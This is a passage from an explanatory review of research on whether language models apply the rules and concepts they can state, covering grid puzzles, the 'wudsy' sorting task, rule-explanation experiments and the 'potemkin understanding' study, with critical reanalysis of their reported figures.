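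The models also produced many correct grids without the intended rule. About 27% of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% of people's. The human figure is uncertain because the team could not classify 19% of the rules people gave for correct grids, and nobody had collected their rules for incorrect grids. As with GPT-4 on MiniARC, the models' rules were more likely than people's to mention cells, pixels and rows, and less likely to mention objects and shapes.

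With images, the models stated the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid. Much of this gap, which resembles the one from 2023, comes from misreading the picture. A model that misreads the grid will produce the wrong output even if it follows the right rule correctly. The models got the size of the grid wrong, put objects slightly out of place or confused colours. Such errors appeared in 49% of o3's answers, 60% of Claude's and 77% of Gemini's.

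The researchers also checked whether each stated rule accurately described the grid that came with it, whether or not the grid was right. It did in 92–98% of cases when the puzzles were written as numbers and 94–97% when they were images. This is much more consistent than GPT-4 was on MiniSCAN, but the test is also easier because the model produced the rule and the grid in the same run. It could have found the grid first and then described what it had done. In the 2023 study, GPT-4 applied the rule in a fresh run without seeing the examples.

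### Separate runs in 2026

*PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) comes closer to testing consistency across separate runs. It gave five models the 400 training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, the original collection of coloured-grid puzzles that inspired MiniARC and ConceptARC. In one run, the model wrote the rule as a Python program. In others, it judged whether five pairs of grids followed the rule, made up a new pair, repaired a faulty pair, or worked backwards from an output grid to a possible input. Every run included the demonstrations, but none included the program the model had written.

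The study's headline figure is that when a model's program was correct but its answer in another run was wrong, the two agreed only 21.1% of the time. Counting only wrong answers almost guarantees low agreement, because a wrong verdict on a pair of grids must contradict a program that handles that pair correctly.

A figure that includes the right answers is more useful. The study's published counts imply that correct programs agreed with 97% of GPT-5.4's verdicts on pairs of grids. The figures were 95% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 93% for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5, and 83% for MiniMax M2.5. For new pairs that the models made up, agreement ranged from 84% to 96%. These percentages are not corrected for chance. When most of the pairs are faulty, a model can agree with many verdicts by luck, but it is much less likely to make up a valid pair that way.

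Some of the remaining disagreement is ordinary unreliability. Beger and colleagues took 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had passed all five tests and tested it again. When the model took each of the five tests once, it failed at least one in 25.5% of trials. When it took a single test five times, it failed at least once in 20.2% of trials, averaged over the five kinds of test. Without the test that asks the model to make up new pairs, the figures were 15.0% and 14.4%. Most of the apparent contradictions between different uses of a rule would therefore also appear if the researchers repeated the same question.

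The models did worse on 50 new puzzles that the team wrote for the study. With a correct program, agreement on verdicts ranged from 72% to 94%, although some of these figures rest on as few as 50 verdicts. The models also rarely wrote a correct program. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote one in 25% of attempts but produced the right output grid in 64%. For GPT-5.4 the figures were 14% and 31%, and the other three models also produced correct grids more often than correct programs.

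On these puzzles, models were better at producing what the rule required than at stating the rule, the reverse of the 2023 claim. Part of the difference comes from the scoring, because a program had to work on many grids while an output grid had to be right only once. About 85% of the failed programs ran but gave a wrong grid, so programming errors were not the main problem.

*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) provides another check on how mistakes compound. It tests models on 1,600 newly generated puzzles, each with three demonstrations and ten test grids, the same number of test items as in MiniSCAN. The best openly available model tested, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the grids right, slightly less than GPT-4's raw score on MiniSCAN. If its mistakes had been independent, it would have got all ten grids right on about 1% of the puzzles, but it did so on 23.2%.

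Models with similar raw scores can have very different task accuracies. Qwen3.5-27B's mistakes were concentrated in some of the puzzles. It may have found the rule in the other puzzles and followed it reliably, or those puzzles may just have been easier. Mondorf and colleagues did not score stated rules, so their results can't show which explanation is right.

### How far the gap persists

For the grid puzzles that recent models can solve, the 2023 gap between stating a rule and applying it has mostly closed. The better models usually produce the right result when they have the right rule, and more of their failures come from not finding it. Studies in other areas also suggest that finding the rule is now harder than applying it.

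*Analysis of Error Sources in LLM-based Hypothesis Search for Few-Shot Rule Induction* (Parab, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested a model on 100 problems, each based on a rule about lists of numbers. For each problem, the model proposed 64 rules, narrowed them to eight and turned these into programs. At least one of the 64 was correct for only 46.4% of the problems. When a correct rule survived the cut, the resulting program solved the test item 95.9% of the time. That figure somewhat overstates how well the model carried out stated rules, because it could also revise the programs against the examples. It solved 37% of the test items even when none of the proposed rules was correct. Like the program condition in the 2023 experiments, the study also measures how well the model translates rules into code, not how well it applies them itself.

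*Typological Feature Induction as a Benchmark for Inductive Metalinguistic Reasoning* (2026) tests whether models can identify a language's grammatical features from sample text, without asking them to apply a rule. When the models could not recall facts about the language, they struggled and fell back on the pattern most common among the world's languages.

There is still evidence that stating a rule and acting on it are less closely linked in models than in people. *HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026) uses text games with hidden rules. Across 48 combinations of model and task, models that stated the rules better also tended to play more efficiently. The correlation was 0.54 for models and 0.85 for people, where 1 means the two rankings match perfectly. The lower figure does not show where the models fail, since a model can also succeed by copying an earlier example without having found the rule.

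Failures to carry out a known rule are clearest in long procedures. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) describes a test in which Llama-3.1-70B had to say whether all the numbers in a sequence were positive. The researchers told it to start with the answer yes, read from left to right, and change the answer to no if it reached a number that wasn't positive. This helped with short and medium sequences, but accuracy still collapsed as the sequences grew longer. The model had been given the correct rule, so the failure was in carrying it out. Llama-3.1-70B is not a reasoning model, so the result may not hold for current models.

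For a procedure like this, the model can write a short program and let a computer run it, which is why the rules in the 2023 study worked so well. Some rules are hard to write as code, though. Berman's *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again* describes a system that originally generated Python programs to solve grid puzzles. For the harder second version of the puzzles, he replaced the programs with plain English instructions, because the changes to the grids were often too complex to express neatly in code. A computer can't run such instructions directly, so the language model has to carry them out.

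## Stating a rule, then sorting single objects by it

Judging whether a single object fits a rule is simpler than producing a whole list or grid, and Loo and colleagues tested it directly. In their task about "wudsy" objects, GPT-4 stated a rule and then sorted objects. About 96% of its labels matched the rule it had just stated, and they matched almost as often when the rule was wrong. This is the strongest evidence against a general gap between stating a rule and applying it.

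### How the sorting task works

The task comes from an earlier study of how people learn concepts. Each object has a size, a colour and a shape, and the objects arrive in groups of one to five. The learner decides which objects in a group are "wudsy", a made-up word for objects that fit a hidden rule, and sees the correct labels before the next group. Each rule stays the same for 25 groups, or about 75 objects.

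Of the 112 hidden rules, 34 are *propositional*, meaning they combine features of the object itself using "and", "or" and "not", as in "blue or small". The other 78 are *first-order* rules, which can also depend on the other objects in the group, as in "the only blue object". Under that rule, a large blue circle can be wudsy in one group but not in another.

In the first experiment, GPT-4 only labelled objects. On the last quarter of the objects, when it had seen most of the evidence, it was right 98.7% of the time for propositional rules and 73.7% for first-order rules. People averaged 93.2% and 79.2%.

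In the second experiment, GPT-4 also had to state the rule before it labelled each group. The researchers turned each stated rule into a short program and checked how often the program and GPT-4 gave an object the same label. They did this for all the propositional rules and for a random sample of 16 first-order ones.

| | Propositional rules | First-order rules |
|---|---|---|
| Labels that matched GPT-4's own stated rule | 96.3% | 95.5% (16 rules) |
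| Labels that were correct, last quarter of objects | 93.4% | 68.7% |
| Labels already shown that the stated rule fitted | 90.1% | 76.6% (16 rules) |
| Final stated rules equivalent to the hidden rule | 44.1% | 0% |

If guessing would match the rule half the time, the chance-corrected figures for the first row are 0.93 and 0.91.

### Following a wrong rule

One of the hidden rules was "larger than a blue object". GPT-4's final version was "large and (blue or yellow)", which matched 78% of the labels GPT-4 had seen. The table applies both rules to an invented group of five objects.

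| Object | Wudsy by the hidden rule | Wudsy by GPT-4's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Large yellow circle | Yes | Yes |
| Large blue triangle | Yes | Yes |
| Large green rectangle | Yes | No |
| Medium green circle | Yes | No |
| Small blue circle | No | No |

The other four objects are all larger than the small blue circle, so all four are wudsy under the hidden rule. A model that follows GPT-4's rule with 100% consistency will label only three of the five objects correctly.

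The result for first-order rules is more informative than the one for propositional rules. When a model's labels and its stated rule are both nearly always right, they will agree whether or not the model used the rule. With first-order rules, both were often wrong. The labels were right 68.7% of the time and the rules 76.6% of the time. They agreed on 95.5% of objects, but would have agreed on only about 60% if their mistakes had been unrelated.

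Judging roughly from the same figures, most of GPT-4's mistakes came from proposing a bad rule. About 31% of its labels were wrong, but only 4.5% departed from its stated rule. If the 16 sampled rules are typical, at least 27% of all its labels were therefore wrong even though they followed the rule.

GPT-4 was instructed to give a rule that fit all the labels so far, but its rules often didn't. When the hidden rule was first-order, it tended to list features of objects that had been labeled "wudsy". For example, when the hidden rule was "same color as another object", its final rule was "large circle or medium triangle or (small circle and (not green))", which fit only 39% of the labels. In the sample, only 4.4% of its stated rules used first-order logic, and none of those was correct.

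GPT-4's propositional rules were often almost correct. When the correct rule was "blue or green", its final rule left out blue circles but still fitted 95% of the labels. Such approximations explain how 93% of its labels could be right even though fewer than half of its final rules were correct.

Loo and colleagues also tested a program that learns by weighing explicit rules against the evidence. Its labels matched its most probable rule only about 90% of the time, because its designers had added noise to make it resemble human learners. There is no comparable figure for people. Participants in the original study described their rules, but the descriptions were much vaguer than the rules they seemed to be using.

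### Why it matters that the rule came first

In April 2024, the researchers used gpt-4-1106-preview, a preview version of GPT-4 that was not a reasoning model. Each prompt contained the earlier groups with their correct labels and asked the model to state a rule and then label the next group. GPT-4 did both in a single reply, so the rule was already in its context when it labelled each object.

This test is easier than Qiu and colleagues' test, in which a fresh run received the rule without the examples. Here GPT-4 still had the examples, so it could use them to settle anything its rule left unclear. The rules were also simpler to apply, since most of GPT-4's versions required checking only three features of one object.

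The high agreement also has two possible explanations, because GPT-4 stated its rule before sorting the objects. Loo and colleagues argue that the rule and the labels probably come from the same internal representation. But GPT-4 may instead have followed the rule it had written, even if it would have labeled the objects differently without it.

The accuracy figures somewhat support the second explanation. Having to state a rule lowered GPT-4's accuracy from 98.7% to 93.4% on propositional rules and from 73.7% to 68.7% on first-order ones. If the same representation had produced the labels in both experiments, stating it should have made little difference. GPT-4 seems to have used something in the examples that its stated rules left out. But the evidence is limited because the model went through each list of objects only once per experiment.

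A better test would have the model state its rule in one run and label the objects in another that did not include the rule. Nobody can now run this test on the same model. When the researchers retested the version with the same name in March 2025, using a slightly different prompt, they could not reproduce its earlier performance, probably because OpenAI had changed it.

The result is still encouraging for someone who wants a model to sort reviews by a description, because they can put the description in the prompt. It is weaker evidence that a stated rule explains how the model sorts when it hasn't been asked to state one.

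### Sorting correctly without being able to state the rule

A model can also sort well but fail to state the rule. In *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024) tested sorting and stating the rule in separate prompts. Each item was a string of five words or numbers, such as "song rome rain snow paris", and a simple rule determined whether it was labeled True or False. The 29 kinds of rule included "contains the word 'lizard'" and "does not contain the word 'pig'".

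The model saw 64 labelled examples and then did one of four things:

- label a new string of the ordinary kind
- label a string altered in a way that the examples had not shown, such as with a misspelling or a translated word
- choose between two statements of the rule
- state the rule in its own words

The altered strings test whether a model follows the intended rule or a cruder pattern. For example, a model that answers True to "parisian" when the rule requires "paris" has not learned the exact rule.

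The table gives averages for the three kinds of rule that each model sorted best. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and the three models above it in the table are smaller versions.

| Model | Labels ordinary strings correctly | Labels altered strings correctly | Picks the right statement of two | States the rule correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada (350 million) | 95.8% | 82.2% | 51.0% | 0% |
| Babbage | 91.7% | 72.6% | 51.0% | 0% |
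| Curie (13 billion) | 93.8% | 76.1% | 43.8% | 1.0% |
| GPT-3 (175 billion) | 99.0% | 89.8% | 44.8% | 7.3% |
| GPT-4 (size not published) | 100% | 93.1% | 100% | 71.9% |

All five models sorted ordinary strings well, but only GPT-4 could usually state the rule. The smaller models' failures to state it are hard to interpret, because their lower scores on altered strings suggest that they had not learned the intended rule. GPT-4 always chose the right statement when given two, so its remaining difficulty was in composing one. Each model worked on its own best three kinds of rule, so the models were not all working on the same rules.

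The researchers trained GPT-3 on labelled strings, including altered ones, so that they could study a model that definitely followed the rules. On ten kinds of rule, the trained model labelled more than 90% of both ordinary and altered strings correctly. When they asked it to state those rules, it got none of the 200 right.

They then trained the model further on 500 correct statements, each time leaving out one kind of rule and testing the model on that kind. It still scored zero on seven of the ten kinds, and its best score on the others was 40%. It often named the right word but gave the wrong condition. For example, when a string had to contain "throw" at least three times, the model wrote that the string repeats "throw" and contains "throw".

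Some errors in choosing between two statements were also systematic. For rules of the form "does not start with" a certain word, the model trained only on labels picked the right statement 8% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Something in the wrong statements must have made the model more likely to choose them. Training on this kind of choice raised the figure to 73%.

A wrong statement might still describe what a model is doing, if the model has learned a different rule that gives the same labels. The researchers read hundreds of statements to check for this and found no such case, because every wrong statement contradicted some examples in the prompt. GPT-3's labels nearly always followed the intended rule, so they must also have contradicted its wrong statements.

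Sherburn and colleagues suggest that training GPT-3 on labels may have just added one simple step at the end of the network, which turns its existing internal signals into True or False. The rest of the network would then contain no description of that step for GPT-3 to state. They did not test this idea, and it would not apply to GPT-4, which learned the rules from examples in its prompt and could state most of them.

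Sherburn and colleagues had finished most of this work by June 2023, and the sharp improvement from GPT-3 to GPT-4 suggests that the failure was partly due to weak models. The work also shows how much the order of the requests can matter. Loo and colleagues' GPT-4 had its stated rule in its context and followed it, while the trained GPT-3 sorted without a stated rule and then could not describe what it had done. Differences between the models could explain some of this contrast.

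### Acting on a rule in a game

More recent models still sometimes act on patterns that they can't state. In *HERO'S JOURNEY*, Zheng, Misra and colleagues (2026) had six models play a game in which they had to defeat a castle's guardian. Each guardian has a class, such as ranger, and a role, such as berserker. A hidden rule links these to what the player has to do, and the only clues are records of earlier adventures, some of them irrelevant.

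In four of the eight tasks, the rule determines which weapon the player needs. For example, the class might determine the weapon's size, and the role might determine its colour. In the other four, the rule determines which extra step the player needs, such as drinking a potion, and whether it comes before or after buying the weapon. The player has enough moves to try every option, but gets full marks only for succeeding on the first attempt. The researchers also asked each model to state the rule, and another model graded the statement.

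For models, the correlation between stating the rule and playing efficiently was 0.54 overall. It was 0.72 on the weapon tasks but only 0.36 on the extra-step tasks, which is low enough that it could be due to chance.

Some models were much better at playing a task than at stating its rule, or the reverse. In one task, the guardian's class determines the weapon unless the guardian has one particular role, which always calls for the same weapon. Gemini-3.1-Flash scored 0.60 out of 1 for playing this task but zero for stating the rule, while people scored 0.78 for playing and 1.00 for stating the rule. On one of the extra-step tasks, GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.03 for playing and 0.42 for stating the rule.

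Models may get some answers right by copying from the records without using a rule. If the records mention only a few weapons, a player who picks one of them at random will often be right. When Zheng and colleagues varied how many useful records two of the models received, the scores on one task followed the odds of a lucky pick more closely than they followed the amount of evidence for the rule.

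When a model knows a rule but fails to act on it, the likely cause is different: the game requires a series of correct moves. GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.10 higher when it only had to name the right weapon in a single reply than when it had to play, and the difference was 0.27 for the extra-step tasks. But Qwen3.5-27B did better at the extra-step tasks by playing than by answering directly, perhaps because it could try again after a mistake in the game.

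The human figures are only a rough guide, since they come from seven people who each attempted one version of each task. People who knew the rule also lost marks by mistyping names or going to the wrong place.

### Applying a formula in a separate run

*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* includes a test in which models applied their own rules. The model first read a school-level word problem and wrote a general formula for the answer. For example, if a business makes *a* items a day, sets aside *b* and then *c* of them, and sells the rest for *d* dollars each, the formula for its daily revenue is (*a* − *b* − *c*)*d*. In a second run, the model received its formula with new numbers. If *a* = 347, *b* = 89, *c* = 53 and *d* = 17, the answer is 3,485.

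Qwen3-32B wrote a correct formula for 191 of the 214 problems and then got the right answer for 181 of those 191 (95%). When the largest number in each problem had 13 digits, it got only 90 of the 191 right. The difficulty was probably the arithmetic, since the model scored about the same on all 214 of these problems when it solved them directly from the same list of quantities (45.3%) as when it used its own formula (43.5%). The researchers had also switched off the model's ability to reason at length before answering.

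A model can get the right answer without following the rule it had. The same researchers gave Qwen3-32B a written procedure for adding two numbers digit by digit and told it to record every step. With five-digit numbers, it got 90 of 100 sums right, but only 24 of those came with correct steps. For 55,900 + 40,560, it gave the correct total, 96,460, although its recorded steps led to 100,000, so it must have found the total some other way. Labels that match a correct rule are therefore weak evidence that a model used that rule. The agreement that Loo and colleagues found between GPT-4's labels and its wrong rules is harder to explain away.

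When Llama-3.1-70B failed to scan long sequences of numbers correctly, it was also following a rule it had been given, not one it had proposed. A small error rate per number may be enough to explain that failure. A model that handles each number correctly 99.5% of the time, with independent mistakes, would process 500 numbers without an error in only 8% of attempts. Sorting a single object takes a few steps at most, which is one reason to expect models to do better at it.

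## Defining a concept, then recognising and producing instances

The "wudsy" rules existed only inside an experiment, so GPT-4 had to work each one out before it could state it. Training data, by contrast, contains many definitions of ordinary concepts such as a haiku or the sunk cost fallacy, so a model can repeat a definition whether or not it can apply the concept. Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 such concepts and found that 94.2% of their definitions were correct. After defining a concept correctly, the models still misclassified about 28% of examples and failed in 40% of their attempts to write or edit an example.

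GPT-4 followed its own rules for the wudsy objects much more closely, probably because each rule was in its context. The newer study's classification question names the concept but doesn't repeat the model's definition.

### What makes a mistake a potemkin

The word "potemkin" comes from Potemkin villages, elaborate façades with nothing behind them. Mancoridis and colleagues start from how exams work for people. Examiners ask only a few questions, yet they conclude that a student who passes understands the subject. The researchers argue this is reasonable because people misunderstand concepts in a small number of predictable ways. Someone who believes a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one well-chosen question will reveal the mistake.

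They put this formally:

- X is the set of all pieces of text relevant to a concept, including possible definitions and possible examples.
- An *interpretation* f gives each text in X a 1 if it is a valid use of the concept and a 0 if it isn't. The correct interpretation is f*.
- Fₕ is the set of interpretations that people can have, and Fₗ is the set that language models can have.
- A *keystone set* S is a minimal set of texts that a person can get entirely right only by having the correct interpretation. In symbols, if f is in Fₕ and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*.

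A model has *potemkin understanding* if f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S but f ≠ f*. Each text that such a model gets wrong is a potemkin.

Suppose everyone holds one of three views: a haiku has 5, 7 and 5 syllables, it has 5, 8 and 5, or it is any poem of three lines. A single 5-8-5 poem is then a keystone set, because only people with the first view reject it. A model that accepts 5-7-5 poems only if they mention nature would also reject the 5-8-5 poem and pass the test, but it would wrongly reject a 5-7-5 poem about traffic. The test is valid for models only if they have no misunderstandings that people don't also have.

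The logic is sound, but the experiment uses a single keystone question, which asks for a definition, and so must assume that anyone who can define a concept can use it without error. Students who memorise definitions for an exam are a counterexample. The formal definition also treats every mistake as a sign of a wrong interpretation, but a person who knows exactly what a haiku is can still miscount a syllable.

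Mathematics students can misapply a definition even when it is in front of them. In *Classification and Concept Consistency*, first-year students at a highly ranked British university sorted sequences of numbers as increasing, decreasing, both or neither, first without a definition and then with the formal definitions on the lecture theatre screen. By those definitions, 3, 3, 3, … is both increasing and decreasing, and 0, 1, 0, 2, 0, 3, … is neither. The 146 students with complete answers averaged 6.65 correct the first time and 7.82 the second, so the average student still got at least one sequence wrong with the definitions on screen.

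In *Surprises from mathematics education research*, Asghari reviews a similar study by Edwards and Ward, who interviewed eight students on a group theory course. The students kept written definitions beside them while deciding whether various objects met those definitions. When given a newly defined kind of multiplication, students fell back on familiar operations such as multiplying out brackets. One student said, "You have to make the definitions from what something actually is."

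These definitions were new and technical, and most adults would presumably do better with a haiku. But nobody knows how people would score on the potemkin test, because Mancoridis and colleagues gave it only to models. From inspecting the models' mistakes, they argue that people who understand the concepts would not make them. They print examples, but chose them to illustrate the point.

The best-known example is an ABAB poem whose lines ended in "out", "frost", a blank and "lost". GPT-4o had to fill the blank with a word that rhymed with "out", but it chose "soft". That sounds similar to "frost" and "lost", so GPT-4o may have matched the neighbouring lines instead of the first one. A person could make the same mistake but would probably notice it when reading the poem back.

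In another example, GPT-4o stated that any two sides of a triangle must together be longer than the third. When then asked for a third side to go with sides of 7 and 2, it gave a length that was not between 5 and 9, as the rule requires. Neither rhyme schemes nor triangles are among the 32 concepts, so these examples don't count toward the published rates.

### The concepts and the labels

The 32 concepts are 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. The researchers graded the definitions themselves. A definition of a Shakespearean sonnet, for example, had to give the full rhyme scheme and mention iambic pentameter. They then set three tasks.

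| Task | Literary techniques | Game theory | Psychological biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | 5 true and 5 false examples per concept, written by the researchers or taken from recent poetry competitions | 5 true and 5 false examples per concept, written by economics PhD students | 40 Reddit posts, each judged for two biases |
| Generate | Write an example that meets three random constraints, such as using dialogue and including the word "gravity" | Build a table of payoffs that meets numerical conditions | Write an example that shows two biases and avoids a third |
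| Edit | Fill in a missing part so that the text fits the concept or doesn't | Change an example so that it starts or stops fitting | Add one line of dialogue that introduces or removes a bias |
| Who checked the generated and edited examples | The researchers | A program | Psychologists |

The paper reports 3,159 labels in total, but its figures for the three tasks (2,030, 224 and 791) add up to 3,045.

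Several of these tasks require more than understanding the concept, so a model that fails to generate a correct instance has not always misunderstood it. One game theory prompt asks for a 3 × 3 payoff table with no repeated numbers and a given number of Pareto optimal outcomes, meaning outcomes where no player could do better without another doing worse. A person who understands Pareto optimality could easily get this wrong on the first attempt. In the literary tasks, a model might write a good analogy but break a rule against using adjectives.

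The labels for psychological biases are the weakest part of the data. The posts came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. In one, a 19-year-old describes a girlfriend who hides her phone and rarely talks about herself, and says he worries that he isn't good enough for her. Psychologists hired through a freelance website judged whether he showed "naive cynicism", the assumption that other people act from selfish motives, and the "spotlight effect", an exaggerated sense of how much others notice him. Three psychologists judged each case, and the majority decided the label. They were also shown a definition of the bias, which the models' question did not include.

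### What the rates show

The models misclassified examples about 28% of the time. The headline potemkin rate for classification is 0.55 because the researchers doubled the raw error rate to correct for chance. They did not double the rates for generation and editing, but the paper lists all three together under the same name. By raw error rate, the models were better at classifying examples than at producing them, but the published rates show the reverse.

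The rates also vary widely by subject, which the overall figures don't show. The table gives simple averages over the seven models, calculated from each model's published results.

| Subject | Classify: raw error | Classify: potemkin rate | Generate: error | Edit: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27% | 0.55 | 40% | 34% |
| Game theory | 21% | 0.42 | 71% | 42% |
| Psychological biases | 35% | 0.69 | 16% | 29% |

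In game theory, the models judged examples fairly well but usually failed to produce one when asked. With psychological biases, they could nearly always write a convincing example but often disagreed with the experts when judging real posts. The study therefore shows a gap between defining a concept and using it, whether to judge examples or to produce them. Which use is harder seems to depend on the material. A payoff table must satisfy exact conditions, while a model that writes its own story about a bias can make the bias obvious.

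DeepSeek-R1, the only reasoning model of the seven, misclassified 9% of the game theory examples, the best result of any model, but 41% of the Reddit posts, which tied for the worst. It may understand biases poorly, but labels on which experts could reasonably differ would produce the same pattern. The correction for chance is also less reliable for the posts. The other two subjects had equal numbers of true and false examples, but the posts were not required to. If 70% of the labels were "no", a model that always answered "no" would be wrong 30% of the time and have a potemkin rate of 0.6, close to GPT-4o's rate of 0.62.

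Game theory accounts for 630 of the 791 edited examples, so the overall editing rate of 40% is weak evidence about the other two subjects.

Mancoridis and colleagues considered whether a definition is too small a test. In a simulation, they counted a model as understanding a concept only if it answered ten more classification questions correctly. Models met this standard for 19% of the concepts they could define. When models also had to classify four examples correctly beforehand, the figure rose to 40%. Mancoridis and colleagues call the improvement modest, but ten out of ten is a severe standard. A model that is right 85% of the time, with independent mistakes, would meet it only about 20% of the time. Adding four classification questions about doubled the pass rate, which suggests that examples are a useful addition to definitions when testing a model.

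### Judging its own examples

A model may disagree with expert labels because it has a consistent idea of the concept that differs from the experts', or because it has no consistent idea of it. To distinguish these cases, the researchers had nine models write five examples and five non-examples of each concept, for a total of 320 texts per model. In a separate query, each model then judged whether each of its texts was an example. This tests a form of generator-validator consistency. *Incoherence* is the share of judgements that contradict what the model had set out to write, doubled in the same way.

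The table compares incoherence with the potemkin rate for classifying other people's examples and the result of an automated test on general knowledge. All three columns use the doubled scale.

| Model | Other people's examples | Its own examples (incoherence) | Automated test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.36 |
| Llama-3.3 | 0.57 | 0.19 | 0.82 |
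| o1-mini | not tested | 0.16 | 0.66 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.57 | 0.13 | 0.38 |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.66 | 0.13 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.54 | 0.09 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.47 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| o3-mini | not tested | 0.03 | 0.66 |
| Overall | 0.55 | 0.22 | 0.62 |

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet contradicted themselves on about 32% and 31% of their own texts, which fits Mancoridis and colleagues' conclusion that models hold conflicting versions of the same concept. The conclusion fits the other seven models less well. They contradicted themselves on fewer than 10% of their texts, and o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 did so on 2% or less. Gemini 2.0 Flash misclassified 27% of other people's examples but fewer than 5% of its own.

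Incoherence therefore can't explain most of the potemkins in most of the models. The models may have applied concepts consistently, but in ways that differed from the labels. The examples they generated were probably also more typical, and so easier to judge. The data don't show how much each factor contributed.

The two high scores also need an explanation, because they come from models that did comparatively well at the other tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's incoherence was 1.04 in game theory, slightly worse than guessing. A model that answered "no" to every text would score exactly 1, because half of the texts were meant to be examples. A strong preference for one answer could therefore produce this result even if the model didn't have two conflicting ideas of a Nash equilibrium. We can't tell whether this happened, because the published scores don't separate the two kinds of error.

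The three reasoning models, o1-mini, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, were all fairly coherent, but coherence did not generally improve their use of concepts. DeepSeek-R1 contradicted itself less than the non-reasoning model DeepSeek-V3 and classified examples slightly better. However, it was no better at generating examples, and it failed 52% of the editing tasks, while DeepSeek-V3 failed 36%.

### Whether the automated test gives a lower bound

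Expert labels are expensive, so the researchers also devised a test that needs none beyond an existing exam. It uses questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and has four steps:

1. The model answers a question, and the test continues only if the answer is right.
2. The model writes five new questions about the same concept.
3. It answers each new question, then rewrites its answer to include a subtle error.
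4. In separate prompts, it grades both versions as correct or incorrect.

A potemkin is any grade that differs from the expected one. The models gave such a grade about 31% of the time, and doubling that gives 0.62.

In the paper's example, Claude wrote a question in which one person's father's grandfather was the brother of another person's mother's grandfather. It answered that the two people would be third cousins, then graded that answer as incorrect. The answer was correct, because the children of brothers are first cousins, their grandchildren are second cousins and their great-grandchildren are third cousins.

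Mancoridis and colleagues' argument that self-disagreement gives a lower bound works for the raw share of rejected answers, as long as every mistake counts as a misunderstanding, but it doesn't work for the doubled figure. Suppose 90% of a model's answers are right and 80% of its grades are right, whether the answer being graded is right or wrong. It will reject 18% of its answers wrongly and 8% rightly, or 26% in total. The model makes at least one mistake in 28% of cases, so 26% is a valid lower bound. Doubling gives 0.52, which is higher than both the share of cases with a mistake and the model's corrected error rate as a grader, 0.40. The measured figure combines mistakes from two tasks, so it can exceed the error rate in either one.

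The deliberately wrong answers cause a different problem. The researchers included them to catch models that approve everything, but a model may approve such an answer for any of these reasons:

- The answer contains an error, and the model misses it. This is a real failure to judge.
- The rewrite did not introduce an error, so the answer is still right and the model correctly approves it. The test counts a potemkin, although the model both knew the answer and graded it properly.
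- The first answer was wrong, and the rewrite happened to correct it. The model did make a mistake, but if it also rejected the first answer, the test counts that mistake twice.

The second case weakens the claim of a lower bound the most. The prompt asks for an error subtle enough to be plausible, and a model may fail at that by changing only the wording, even if it understands the concept well enough to write an obviously false statement about it. The prompt also lets the model leave an answer unchanged if it is already wrong, but this prevents the third case only if the model notices the error.

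The grading instructions add strictness by allowing the model to approve an answer only if everything in it, including the reasoning, is completely correct. The model could therefore reject a right answer because of a loose explanation. Some of the questions may also be ambiguous because the model wrote them, although the researchers read them and found them relevant to the concept.

So the 0.62 is better understood as twice the rate at which models disagree with themselves than as a minimum. It could be too high for the reasons above, or too low because models approve some wrong answers. The test also ranks the models quite differently from the incoherence test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the second-worst incoherence but the best result here, while Gemini 2.0 Flash had low incoherence and the worst result here. If both tests measured how coherent a model's concepts are, their rankings should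 be more alike.

### Strategies and definitions in newer models

All nine of these models are old, but newer ones can still describe a correct course of action and then fail to take it. *Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026) tested two small OpenAI models on Hotelling markets, a standard problem in economics in which rival sellers choose where to locate. GPT-4.1-mini described a correct strategy in roughly 30% of cases but carried one out in only 1 of 135.

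GPT-5-mini did better. With one prompting method, it described a correct strategy in 25.9% of cases and acted correctly in the same share, and the paper concludes that the gap had closed. But equal success rates don't show that a model does what it describes. The same table lists a gap of 14.8% for that condition, which seems to be the share of cases in which the model described the right strategy and then did something else. If so, with 27 cases per condition, it acted on only three of its seven correct descriptions, and its other four correct actions followed incorrect ones.

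A larger study, *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (Ejaz, Peña and Herbold, 2026), tested whether models can recognise a correct definition. It used 4,618 definitions from an international standard and a faulty version of each, which a program made by either deleting a phrase or replacing words with related ones. For example, in the definition of an ontology as a structure of the "terms" used to describe a domain, the program replaced "terms" with "relation". The models saw correct and faulty definitions and had to say whether each was correct.

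| Model | Accepted correct definitions | Rejected definitions with a phrase missing | Rejected definitions with words replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, reasoning | 74.6% | 48.4% | 83.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.8% | 91.6% | 98.3% |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning | 33.2% | 93.9% | 99.0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 32.9% | 87.2% | 96.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.2% | 89.6% | 95.5% |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 16.3% | 94.4% | 98.7% |

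Five of the six models rejected most definitions, whether correct or faulty, so their success in rejecting the faulty ones is less impressive than it looks. On an even mix of correct and faulty definitions, the models' verdicts would have been right between 56% and 69% of the time.

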